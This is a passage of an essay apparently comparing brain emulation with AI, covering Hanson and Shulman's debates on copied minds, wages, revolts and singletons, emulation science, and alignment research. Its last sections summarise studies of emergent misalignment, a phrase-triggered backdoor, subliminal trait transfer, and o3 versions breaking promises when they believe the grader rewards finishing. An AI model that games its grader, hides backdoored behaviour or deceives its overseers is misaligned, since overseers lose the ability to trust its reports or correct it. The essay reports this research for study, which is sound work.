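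They add that using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make things worse. Researchers will be tempted to do this, by training the model until it performs well, because nobody can measure how every connection in a human brain changes over hours and days. Each gap filled this way adds something that works but may not work the way a human brain does. The result might resemble the original person for half a minute and then slowly become someone else. Secrecy might keep the intermediate results from AI companies, but a project this large would employ thousands of people over many years, and some of them would change jobs and could take what they had learned with them.

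One reply is that different kinds of brain research carry different risks. Models of how neurons learn could be very useful to AI developers, while a map of a brain's wiring might not be, since it shows what an animal has learned but not how it learned it. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex, where most learning seems to happen, for decades, so a complete map might add little there. It could add more in the older parts of the brain that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion. AI developers have mostly ignored these parts, and understanding them might help in designing a well-disposed AI. However, recordings of brain activity might themselves serve as training data, as human writing already has.

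Another reply is that AI companies are advancing so quickly without neuroscience that a little help from it would hardly matter. This is plausible for companies, but it also weakens the case for emulation. If AI is about to arrive anyway, emulation can come first only if AI development is halted, and during a halt any brain research that leaked to people ignoring the ban would matter much more.

To estimate how much the spillover matters, suppose, again for illustration, that emulation followed by AI carries two risks of 15%, or about 28% in total, while direct AI carries a risk of 30%. If a research push that falls short leaves the world with neuromorphic AI and a 40% risk, the push reduces the danger only if it has more than an 82% chance of reaching emulation first. Most ambitious research projects have far worse odds than that. If a failed push would raise the risk from AI only to 30.5%,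 because the companies had little to learn from it, a chance of 18% would be enough.

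## Economic and evolutionary analyses: what many competing emulations would do to humanity

If emulation came first and no single upload pulled ahead of everyone else, the world would fill with working copies of people. Hanson describes this world in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and in a later book, *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects employers, lenders and the emulations themselves to keep making copies until wages fall to roughly the cost of running one. Ordinary humans could no longer live on their wages, but he thinks they could live well on their investments.

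### How copying sets the wage

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer, already uploaded, who doesn't care whether copies of her exist. Someone offers to pay for one. The copy would start without her job, her possessions or her husband, but it could earn a lawyer's wage. She agrees because she thinks it would find its life worth living. A lender can put up the money for the copy's computer and body, and the copy repays it out of earnings. Even if most lawyers refused such an offer, one who accepted could keep accepting until copies of her made up a large share of all contract lawyers.

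Human populations can't grow this quickly in response to high wages. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century. But each child still took about twenty years to raise and train, whereas a copy of an emulation can start work the same day.

According to Gizmodo, Hanson divides the resulting wage into three parts: hardware rent, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two emulations to compete for the job. To see how the wage reaches that level, suppose a million human lawyers earn $100 an hour, an emulated lawyer costs $10 an hour to run, and clients buy four times as much legal work whenever the price halves.

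| Lawyers at work | Hourly wage | Hourly profit from one more copy | Total hourly pay of all lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 | $90 | $100 million |
| 4 million | $50 | $40 | $200 million |
| 25 million | $20 | $10 | $500 million |
| 100 million | $10 | nothing | $1 billion |

Another copy is profitable in every row except the last, so the copying continues until the wage is $10. If training one superb lawyer costs $10 million and 100 million copies are made, training adds only 10 cents to the cost of each copy. Human lawyers then earn a tenth of their old pay, even though clients spend ten times as much on legal work. If demand grew less as prices fell, total spending might shrink, but the wage would still fall to $10 and keep falling as hardware got cheaper.

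Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a more general model. In it, machines at first do only a few jobs and raise the wages of people whose work complements theirs. Once machines can do most jobs, they mainly replace people, and human wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

Emulations are still far too expensive for any of this to happen soon. By the earlier estimate, running one on 2026 chips would cost at least $20,000 an hour, and it would have to become 200 times cheaper to match the human lawyer. But the same economics apply to AI. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the argument with land and energy as the inputs that eventually run short, and puts the chance of a wage collapse at roughly one in three. If the workers were emulations rather than AIs, those on the lowest wage would be people who want to go on living.

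Hanson doesn't expect poor emulations to be miserable. In *Superintelligence 18*, an instalment of Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book, he comments that most humans who ever lived were poor but not slaves. Poor emulations would work long hours, but they need never be hungry, cold or ill, and their virtual surroundings could look luxurious to us. Another reader replied that emulations who cared about their surroundings would lose their jobs to those who cared only about work.

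### Living on capital

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson guesses how fast such an economy would grow. He notes that growth sped up by a factor of 60 to 250 when farming replaced hunting, and again when industry replaced farming. A third jump of that size would make the world economy double in a week to a month, instead of about 15 years. People who owned land or businesses that built and ran the machines would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, so even a small holding should keep a human in comfort.

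If investments double every month, a person with no other income needs savings of at least two months' spending to avoid running out. For example, someone might spend $3,000 at the start of each month and have the rest double by the end. If she starts with $7,000, she has $8,000 after one month, $10,000 after two and about $4 million after a year. If she starts with $5,000, she has $2,000 after two months and can't pay for the third. Many people in rich and poor countries have less than two months' spending saved. Their main asset is their ability to work, which becomes worthless when emulations can be copied.

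In 1994 Hanson advised people to save, diversify, and if possible sell a fraction of their future wages in exchange for other assets. He thought governments could also tax copies and pay the losers, though he noted in a footnote that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He opposed delaying emulation because, if hardware were much cheaper by the time it worked, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might take nearly every job before anyone else could upload.

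Bostrom is more pessimistic, and thinks most humans might become idle investors scraping by on their savings, unable to afford anti-ageing medicine and other advances. The notes in *Superintelligence 18* call this possible but not especially likely, since humans should do well if they own some capital, don't multiply too fast and don't lose too much of their property to theft or clever manoeuvring. The last condition is the weakest part of this argument. An Econlib post describes its author and Hanson agreeing on much the same forecast, in which humans live well above subsistence and a far larger population of machines earns only enough to keep running.

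### Evicting the unprofitable

In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman asked why billions of poor, clever and fast minds would keep respecting the property of a few slow ones. He imagined a Google server farm that houses millions of copies of Alice, a programmer expert in one language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob, who has learned the new one, offer to do the work for less, and the Alices can no longer pay their rent. Google is about to delete these millions of people, who know each other's minds almost perfectly, and most other emulations expect to be deleted soon too.

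Shulman argued that if emulations won't accept deletion when they stop being profitable, they will probably use their numbers, skills and perhaps weapons to take what they need from the humans who own the hardware. But if they are obedient enough to let whole lineages be deleted, somebody could use the same obedience to build a singleton. Hanson's world of comfortable human investors and freely competing emulations therefore needs workers who are docile enough to accept deletion but too independent to help build a singleton.

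Hanson thought ordinary people would suffice. People in poor societies have put up with mass slavery, the killing of old people who could no longer work, and enormous inequality, and few of those societies were totalitarian. He wrote that "when life is cheap, death is cheap as well." He also listed ways to prevent revolts. Owners could fit bodies with devices that track and disable them, bring in improved versions gradually so that rebels had no obvious moment to act, and avoid housing copies together if they would become obsolete at the same time. They could train one clan in several trades, so that the clan survived when one trade disappeared. They could choose minds that had never rebelled, even in simulated tests. They could also let other copies of the same person own the hardware and shut it off.

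Hanson also mentioned a gentler option: owners could promise each worker a retirement in a slow virtual world. This could be very cheap. An emulation that runs at a thousandth of normal speed needs about a thousandth of the processing, and if hardware halves in price every year, running it forever costs as much as about 18 hours at full speed today, plus storage. Hanson expected societies that avoided such promises to have a substantial competitive advantage. At that price the advantage looks slight, and paying for retirements might well be cheaper than policing millions of frightened workers.

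Shulman agreed that Hanson's methods could work, but said this was his point, since a government with a six-month lead could use them too. Hanson answered that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories without this leading to a totalitarian world. Hanson is right that the dilemma isn't conclusive, because a worker who accepts eviction won't necessarily invade a neighbouring country. But if a clan resists eviction, someone has to enforce it. Human police would be too slow, so the enforcers would be armed and very reliable emulations. Whoever commanded them would have much of what a would-be singleton needs, even if every other emulation were as independent as Hanson supposed.

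### Poor majorities and rich minorities

Hanson also thinks revolts are rarer than Shulman's argument implies. In *If Uploads Come First*, he asks why short people don't rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. He answers that they would have trouble coordinating, they might be the next victims, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups who live apart, so he recommends letting uploads work, trade and borrow alongside everyone else. He warns against taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

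Shulman replied that most genocides of the past hundred years involved robbing and murdering a minority that was richer than average, and that the wealth gaps in those cases were much smaller than those between human investors and emulated workers. He added that humans could lose everything without a massacre. Democracies routinely redistribute income, and if a democracy divided its income equally among all minds, each share might be enough to run an emulation but too little to feed a human.

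Shulman and Hanson may both have the facts right, because they count different things. Shulman starts with genocides and finds rich minorities among the victims, while Hanson starts with all the groups that could be attacked and finds that few are. Hanson's count is more relevant to an investor because it is closer to the chance of being attacked in any given year. But integration protects less than he suggests. German Jews in 1933 lived among other Germans, had fought beside them in the First World War and often married them, and the Nazis still persecuted and murdered them.

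Speed makes both problems worse. To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, a one-minute pause in a conversation with a human feels like almost 17 hours, which would make friendship difficult. A minority with a 0.5% chance each year of losing everything has an even chance of avoiding that for 138 years. But if the risk depends on how long the majority has to grow resentful and make plans, those years should be counted in emulated time. At a thousand times human speed, 138 emulated years pass in about seven weeks, and at five times human speed they take about 28 years.

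### Workers who don't mind being deleted

Shulman explored the half of his dilemma in which emulations are obedient in his 2010 paper on superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argues that competition would favour such groups, partly because they would be more productive.

People do their best work for only part of each day. A superorganism could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy from that saved state whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. The gain depends on how much the copy has to learn first. If a worker at its peak is twice as productive as usual and needs ten minutes to read the file, each hour yields as much work as 100 ordinary minutes. If the reading takes 40 minutes, the hour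 yields only 40 ordinary minutes of work, and a tired worker who already knew the case would have done better. Shulman proposes saving a new state after the reading and making all the copies from that.

Members could also be used in experiments. A superorganism could teach the same subject to thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best student and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation's software in the same way. A worker that cared about its own survival would try to escape.

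Some people may already have the required attitude to being deleted. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought the person survived, and slightly fewer thought the person died. Someone in the first group might regard deletion, followed by a restart from last night's copy, as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others, confident that their remaining copies would look after their families, might accept deletion as soldiers accept death in battle.

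Resetting would also keep workers loyal, as in the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe. If billions of copies of one tested mind staffed the army, civil service and police, they would all want the same things, and there could be an officer for every resident. Shulman thinks such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

A superorganism could also win wars that nobody else would be willing to fight. In Shulman's example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Individuals who care about their own lives would find that unbearable, but a superorganism could replace everything it lost once it had built new hardware with the spoils. If its rivals know this, nuclear deterrence no longer protects them.

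Rival superorganisms could also merge without a war. Treaties between enemies usually fail over inspection, because an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating also learns military secrets. Shulman proposes teams containing copies from each side, running inside a program whose code everyone can read. The team would examine every part of both territories. Its members could send only public messages too short to hide a code in, but any of them could raise the alarm. Afterwards the team would return to its saved state and forget what it had seen. More groups could join until the inspectors covered the world and enforced a single set of rules, creating a singleton without conquest.

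### Do superorganisms pay?

Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. He first objects that a group of short-lived copies of one mind would stop learning. Copies that do different work acquire different skills, and there may be no easy way to merge the copies again. A single mind that is best on average at a thousand tasks is probably worse at each than a specialist.

This is a serious problem for the strictest version of the scheme. A superorganism could get round it by keeping a thousand specialists, all descended from one person, each with its own saved state. But after years in different jobs, the specialists' values could have diverged, and the group would have to test a thousand minds for loyalty instead of one. It might be better to reset only the workers who have to be trustworthy. Guards and inspectors need new ideas less than engineers do, so a superorganism could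 reset the guards and let its engineers drift under their watch. The objection is therefore stronger against superorganisms taking over the economy than against their keeping political control.

His second objection is that making minds more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have already spent a long time adapting people to life in loyal teams. When wages are close to subsistence, even a small handicap could be fatal. If extreme loyalty made workers 10% less productive, the group would need to gain more than 11% from better coordination to break even.

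A critic of *The Age of Em* on Econlib unintentionally supports Shulman's argument by asking why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Nobody would need to alter a mind if a suitable one already existed. If only one adult in a million were both brilliant and selflessly loyal, there would still be several thousand of them, and a superorganism needs only a few. Someone would still have to find them and persuade them to undergo a scan that destroys the brain.

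Finally, Hanson argues that contracts, property and trade would bring most of the same gains more cheaply. Before it is copied, an emulation can agree that each copy's life will end when that copy can no longer pay, much as farmers have always known that they would starve if their farm was bad enough. Copies of different people would need courts and police anyway, so using the same courts among copies of one person would add little cost.

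This seems right for commerce inside a country with working courts. It doesn't answer Shulman's war example, because no court could compel a population to accept 90% losses, or punish a state that had just destroyed its accuser. Hanson's best evidence on that larger scale is that shared values weaken as groups grow. An animal's brain has more unified aims than its family does, and a firm's aims are more unified than a nation's. But no family or nation could copy its members' minds, so the pattern may reflect the difficulty of teaching values more than the difficulty of sharing them. He also points out that minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. Overall, he makes a good case that superorganisms wouldn't automatically absorb the economy, but he doesn't refute Shulman's argument that one could police it.

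Shulman concludes that emulations make a singleton easier to form than people might expect. This raises the risk that a singleton with terrible values takes over, but lowers the risk of endless competition with nobody in control. He suggests choosing and training the first emulations with great care, because a later singleton might inherit their character.

### What endless competition would select

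Bostrom had described that second risk in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined uploads that could buy ready-made modules for planning, calculation or negotiation, each better than the matching part of their own minds. Those who replaced more of themselves would earn more. Eventually the economy might consist of firms and software that did every task extremely well but had no conscious experience. In another scenario, the minds remain conscious but work all the time, because those who stop for jokes, love or music fall behind. People may enjoy such things partly because wit and artistry were once hard-to-fake displays of ability, but emulations could prove their ability by taking a test.

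A very small handicap is enough. Suppose two lineages each own half the economy, and one invests all its wealth while the other spends 1% of its wealth every month on friendship and music. The second lineage's share falls to 47% after a year, 23% after ten years, and about a quarter of 1% after fifty. While the economy grows fast, that lineage can still get richer every year. Once growth ends, its total wealth shrinks along with its share, and fewer and fewer people anywhere enjoy music.

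Hanson predicts something similar on a smaller scale. He expects selection to favour minds that earn the greatest long-term return for their lineage, and to remove "frills" that don't contribute. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would dwindle, and in the long run those who copied themselves recklessly would too. Investors would speed up this selection by lending to people with unusual and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay.

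He finds that future less dreadful than Bostrom does. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who reject it to parents who disown a child, and asks them first to look closely at how their descendants would live and what they would be proud of. Foragers likewise despised farming life, and farmers despised factory life. The same instalment lists reasons why hard-working emulations might be happy, including selection for people who like working and the absence of injuries. None of these reasons applies if the minds stop being conscious, and in an economy that pays only for output, nobody would have a financial reason to notice.

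Bayesian Investor's *ems evolve* (2017) objects that people sometimes use Bostrom's worry as an excuse to oppose emulation in particular. This is partly fair, because evolution would also act on biological people and AI systems if nobody controlled it. But copying makes evolution much faster, which could leave a few months of warning instead of a few decades. Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, since any smaller power that protected music and friendship would have to compete with others that didn't.

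Randal Koene starts from the same Darwinian premise and recommends that people join the competition. He holds that selection operates everywhere and at every scale, that the worldwide cooperation needed to build a reliably friendly superintelligence is unrealistic, and that a machine able to learn and adapt couldn't have permanently fixed friendly goals anyway. Today no person is intelligent enough to leave everyone else helpless. Koene wants to preserve that balance by moving people onto faster, more adaptable hardware so that they can keep up with AI as it develops.

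His doubts about worldwide cooperation are reasonable, but copying is a problem for his remedy. Humans have a balance of intelligence partly because the best lawyer can take only so many cases. If she could be copied into 100 million offices, the second-best lawyer would gain little by uploading, because he would be competing with her in every one. Most people who uploaded would therefore still live on their capital. They would be rich and might live for a very long time (Hanson thinks an upload who resisted copying could be effectively immortal), but others would be in charge.

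### Votes and property when minds can be copied

People who never uploaded would be in an even weaker position, because they would be a small minority and much slower than the emulations. If parliament allowed a month for debate on a bill, emulations running a thousand times as fast would have the equivalent of 83 years to prepare. IEEE Spectrum predicts that such speeds would marginalise human committees and regulators even if nobody abolished them.

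Giving each emulation a vote would hand elections to whoever could afford the most copies. At $10 an hour, running a copy for all of election day would cost $240. In the 2020 American presidential election, a combined margin of about 43,000 votes in three states prevented a tie in the electoral college. Adding 43,000 voters would cost about $10 million, a tiny fraction of what the campaigns spent.

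One commenter in *Superintelligence 18* proposed giving one vote to each "citizen unit", meaning a person and all of that person's copies. A unit could make as many copies as it could support, but would gain no votes from them. Each unit would also receive a basic income, perhaps a constant fraction of the economy. This would protect humans well, since a person who never uploaded would have the same vote as a clan of a billion copies.

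Other readers soon found problems. Copies grow apart, and after enough years two of them are plainly different people who shouldn't have to share a vote. If copies may leave and found new units, a clan can still manufacture voters, only more slowly. The commenter suggested a yearly quota of new units, tied to economic growth, with the rest waiting their turn or running very slowly until a place came free. If copies may not leave, a unit's leaders can mistreat or delete its members as they like. A billion people with one vote between them might also stop accepting the arrangement. Threats of trouble from excluded people helped extend the vote in Britain from a small minority of men to all adults between 1832 and 1928, a span that emulations running at a thousand times human speed would live through in five weeks.

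Humans could more safely give emulations property rights than voting rights. An emulation that owns its savings, and can sue anyone who steals or enslaves a copy of it, has a reason to support the courts that also protect human investors. This is much of the case for Hanson's policy of integration. Emulations with no rights would have nothing to lose. Voting rights are riskier for humans because a majority of poor emulations could lawfully tax away whatever humans owned, and might have decent motives for doing so. Hanson once guessed that a tiny emulation thinking 260 times as fast as a person could run on 16 watts. On that guess, the roughly 100 watts a human body uses would support about 1,600 emulations at normal speed. Voters who wanted as many good lives as possible could decide that humans use too much energy.

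A country could avoid much of this by limiting copies, for example by requiring that each new one start life with enough money never to need a job. But it would then grow more slowly than its neighbours, and Hanson expects a large black market in cheap copies unless enforcement is worldwide and harsh. He told Gizmodo that minimum wages would have the same weakness. The commenter who proposed citizen units ended up assuming a power strong enough to impose the rules on everyone, and another reader pointed out that such a power would itself be a singleton. Shulman's joint inspection teams could create a singleton without a conquest, if the rival groups agreed to the arrangement before any of them was strong enough to refuse.

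## Laboratory evidence: how close emulation is, and whether altered minds keep their values

None of these futures can begin until somebody emulates a human brain, and the largest brain mapped connection by connection so far is a fruit fly's. AI systems can already finish many programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An emulated person is therefore unlikely to start the first intelligence explosion unless governments halt AI development or AI speeds up brain research.

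Nobody can test whether emulated people would keep their values after being copied or altered, but since 2025 researchers have repeatedly run such tests on AI systems.

### What an emulation needs

An emulation needs a map of the brain, measurements of how its neurons behave, and a computer that can run the resulting model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on all three.

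Making the map destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which.

A connectome doesn't show how a neuron responds to the signals it receives, so researchers also record from living brains. They have never recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, half of a worm's neurons and 1% of a mouse's. Many of these recordings take 1 to 30 readings a second, but a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second.

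The model then has to turn inputs into impulses. One of the simplest rules, "leaky integrate-and-fire", is

*τ · dV/dt = −V + I*

Here *V* is the neuron's voltage, *I* is the input from other neurons, and *τ* sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse to every neuron it connects to, and *V* resets to zero. This rule doesn't change the connections, so a brain that follows only this rule can react but can't learn.

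Zanichelli and colleagues set a much higher minimum for an emulation. It must include nearly all the neurons and an accurate connectome, as well as different cell types, several compartments within each neuron, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and connections that grow and disappear. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

| Brain | Neurons | Best map | Best models |
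|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals | Crawling and simple sensing |
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 | Complete, for both sexes | Walking, feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Simplified networks, not copied from anyone |

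### The worm and the fly

Biologists published the neural wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, after 15 years of work, but forty years later nobody has simulated everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls but doesn't learn, whereas real worms learn which smells lead to food. Other researchers trained a neural network on recordings from 284 worms, but it could predict neural activity for only about 20 seconds.

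One reason is that signals don't always follow the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers switched on individual worm neurons with light and watched how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the connectome didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to. The worm has more than 300 such chemicals of one type alone, about as many as it has neurons.

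In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses (the junctions between neurons) to a virtual body in a physics simulator. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) puts the number of neurons at 139,255 and describes a fly that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. The simulated neurons follow the leaky integrate-and-fire rule, and the fly can't form a memory.

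Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington used a model of a worm's brain to make a fly's body walk, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. Their paper, *The digital sphinx*, describes a trainable layer between the worm's connectome and the fly's legs. The team adjusted this layer by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, until the legs moved like a walking fly's. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training.

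Eon's model brain may still contribute something, since other models built on the fly's wiring have correctly predicted how its circuits control feeding and grooming. But the body's ability to walk is poor evidence that the model reproduces a fly's brain faithfully. A better test would be to silence the same neuron in the model and in living flies and see whether both change in the same way. Carboncopies, whose founder wants people to upload their minds, responded to Eon's announcement by calling for agreed criteria for success.

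### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and this understates the difference. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex whose map researchers published in 2025 contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain, but 523 million synapses, ten times as many as the fly's. People have fully checked only a small fraction of its neurons. In a similar piece of human cortex, they have checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

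Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron in the original worm project and costs about $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Doing it for $1 billion would require a cost of about a cent per neuron, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish larva's. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or about 16 exabytes with the best compression so far.

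Computing power is less of an obstacle than memory and the speed of connections between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a model of a mouse brain takes up 15 to 30 kilobytes. At that size per neuron, a model of a human brain would need between 1.3 and 2.6 petabytes, which would fill the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest AI chips of 2025. AI companies already run far bigger clusters.

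Supercomputers have run networks as large as a human brain region. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) mentions a model of the cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons, which ran 600 times slower than a real one. These networks have roughly the right number of neurons but don't copy any actual person's connections, so they contain nobody's memories or values.

Even a perfect connectome might leave out a launcher's motivation, the thing that matters most. According to *Everything and More*, a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a belief plausibly consists in the role it plays, such as being caused by perception and leading to inferences, so a copy that reproduced the role would have the belief. The paper finds this much less plausible for motivation and conscious experience, which may depend on brain chemistry that a wiring diagram omits. This is a philosophical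 argument, but the worm gives it some support. If modellers leave out or misjudge the chemicals that govern hunger, fear and attachment, they could produce a copy with the original's knowledge but different desires.

### Why AI will probably come first

The largest complete map grew from 300 neurons in 1986 to 139,000 in 2024, doubling about every four years. At that rate, a human map would arrive around 2106. If we start instead from the 25,000 neurons researchers had mapped in the fly's central brain by 2020, the doubling time falls to about 19 months and the date to 2055. Anders Sandberg once estimated a 50% chance of emulation by 2064. Two points are a weak basis for any trend, and a working model can lag decades behind a map, as it has for the worm.

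AI is moving much faster than brain emulation, as METR's measurements show. The companies that build AI employ thousands of people, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

Some projects are now trying to model the human brain sooner. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Such a model could be valuable to medicine even if it were a simulation and not an emulation.

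AI could considerably shorten the wait for emulation. Software already traces neurons, cleans up noisy images and fills gaps in the data. Bradley and Saad think emulation may arrive sooner than current progress suggests if AI speeds up research in general. Suppose emulation would take human researchers another 40 years, with 30 spent on analysis and design and 10 on scanning, animal experiments and building equipment. If AI made the analysis and design a hundred times faster and everything else twice as fast, the work would take about five years.

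But AI that could do 30 years of neuroscience in a few months could probably do AI research too. Its owners would have to choose not to start an intelligence explosion while they waited for the emulation. They might do so if they distrusted AI and wanted a human mind to go first, or governments might force them to. Bradley and Saad imagine a scenario in which AI causes several catastrophes in the 2030s, the world bans more advanced systems, and a company produces the first human emulation in the 2080s.

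Engineers make that emulation, called Emma, by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. They then adjust the result by trial and error, for the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, before she can think coherently. This may well be easier than copying one person accurately, but it would remove much of the reason for preferring an emulation to AI, because no one would have known Emma for forty years before giving her power, and her values would depend heavily on the adjustments.

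### Halfway to an upload

Today's AI already learns from people without anyone scanning their brains. A language model first learns to predict human writing, which almost automatically gives it an understanding of human concepts and values, including moral ones. It also learns how liars and tyrants write. Developers then train it further so that it usually behaves like a helpful and honest character. Whether it adopts the human values it understands depends on this later training.

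One could also train a model on a single person, and Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If you asked it about a childhood event that the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

Somebody who wrote 500 words a day for 50 years would leave about nine million words, or roughly 11 megabytes at ten bits a word. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about a million times as much. The writing can't determine the whole brain, but it may not need to if we only want the writer's values. People have much in common, so a model trained on millions of other writers needs to learn only how this one differs.

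Some evidence suggests that this works for everyday opinions. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer a social survey in their place. The model's answers matched theirs about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. But the survey asked about familiar subjects, and neither an interview nor a diary is likely to show what someone would do with unrivalled power.

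Cole Wyeth's 2025 proposal, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, treats alignment as a kind of uploading. A fast emulation of you would probably want to help you, since it would care about much the same things. So a more capable mind can, at least in principle, share the aims of a less capable one. Wyeth suggests getting close to that result by training an AI to imitate a particular person, which requires no brain scanner.

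Training an AI to imitate a person is attractive because it uses the AI we have instead of waiting for emulation. But it relies on the imitator behaving like the person for the same reasons, and training often produces the right behaviour for the wrong reasons, as when a program learned to recognise rulers instead of tumours. The imitator would also have to become more capable than the person to be much use in an intelligence explosion, and nobody could then check its new decisions against what the person would have done.

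### Changing one habit can change many

A language model is a file of billions of numbers, and training adjusts them. An exact copy has the same dispositions as the original, and ordinary use doesn't change the numbers in either. They change when somebody trains the model further, often to improve one skill.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about politics or ethics. Yet when the researchers asked the retrained model open-ended questions on other subjects, about 20% of its answers were malicious, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

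In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a security class, and the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. The model had apparently generalized from the deceit rather than from the skill of writing insecure code. The researchers also produced a model that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the question, so an inspector who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

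*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarises the common explanation that narrow training selects a harmful character, or "persona", which then governs the model's behaviour on other subjects too. If so, the damage may be easy to repair. Another team at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

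Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They threw out any list that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked the new copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. A model with malicious tendencies passed those on too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

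The transfer generally failed when the two models had different origins. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this. If two networks start with the same weights and one then changes slightly, a small step of training the other on the changed network's outputs, whatever they are about, will move it in the same direction or at least not push it away.

Good behaviour can spread as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced 5% of a model's ordinary training with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The model then did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of good behaviour, and its scores averaged nine percentage points higher across all 53. In another run, the added conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of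 cheating at programming tasks. The researchers later trained both models from the first experiment to give bad medical advice, and the general behaviour of the one trained on the added conversations deteriorated less.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

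### Learning to please the examiner

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, usually an automatic one, to score each attempt. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader rewards. As long as both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model is doing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Then they gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish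 only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and hardly ever otherwise. It often made this choice explicitly in its written reasoning. Across 14 programming tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial questions of coding style, while their preferences between users and developers changed less. In a separate experiment, training a different model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

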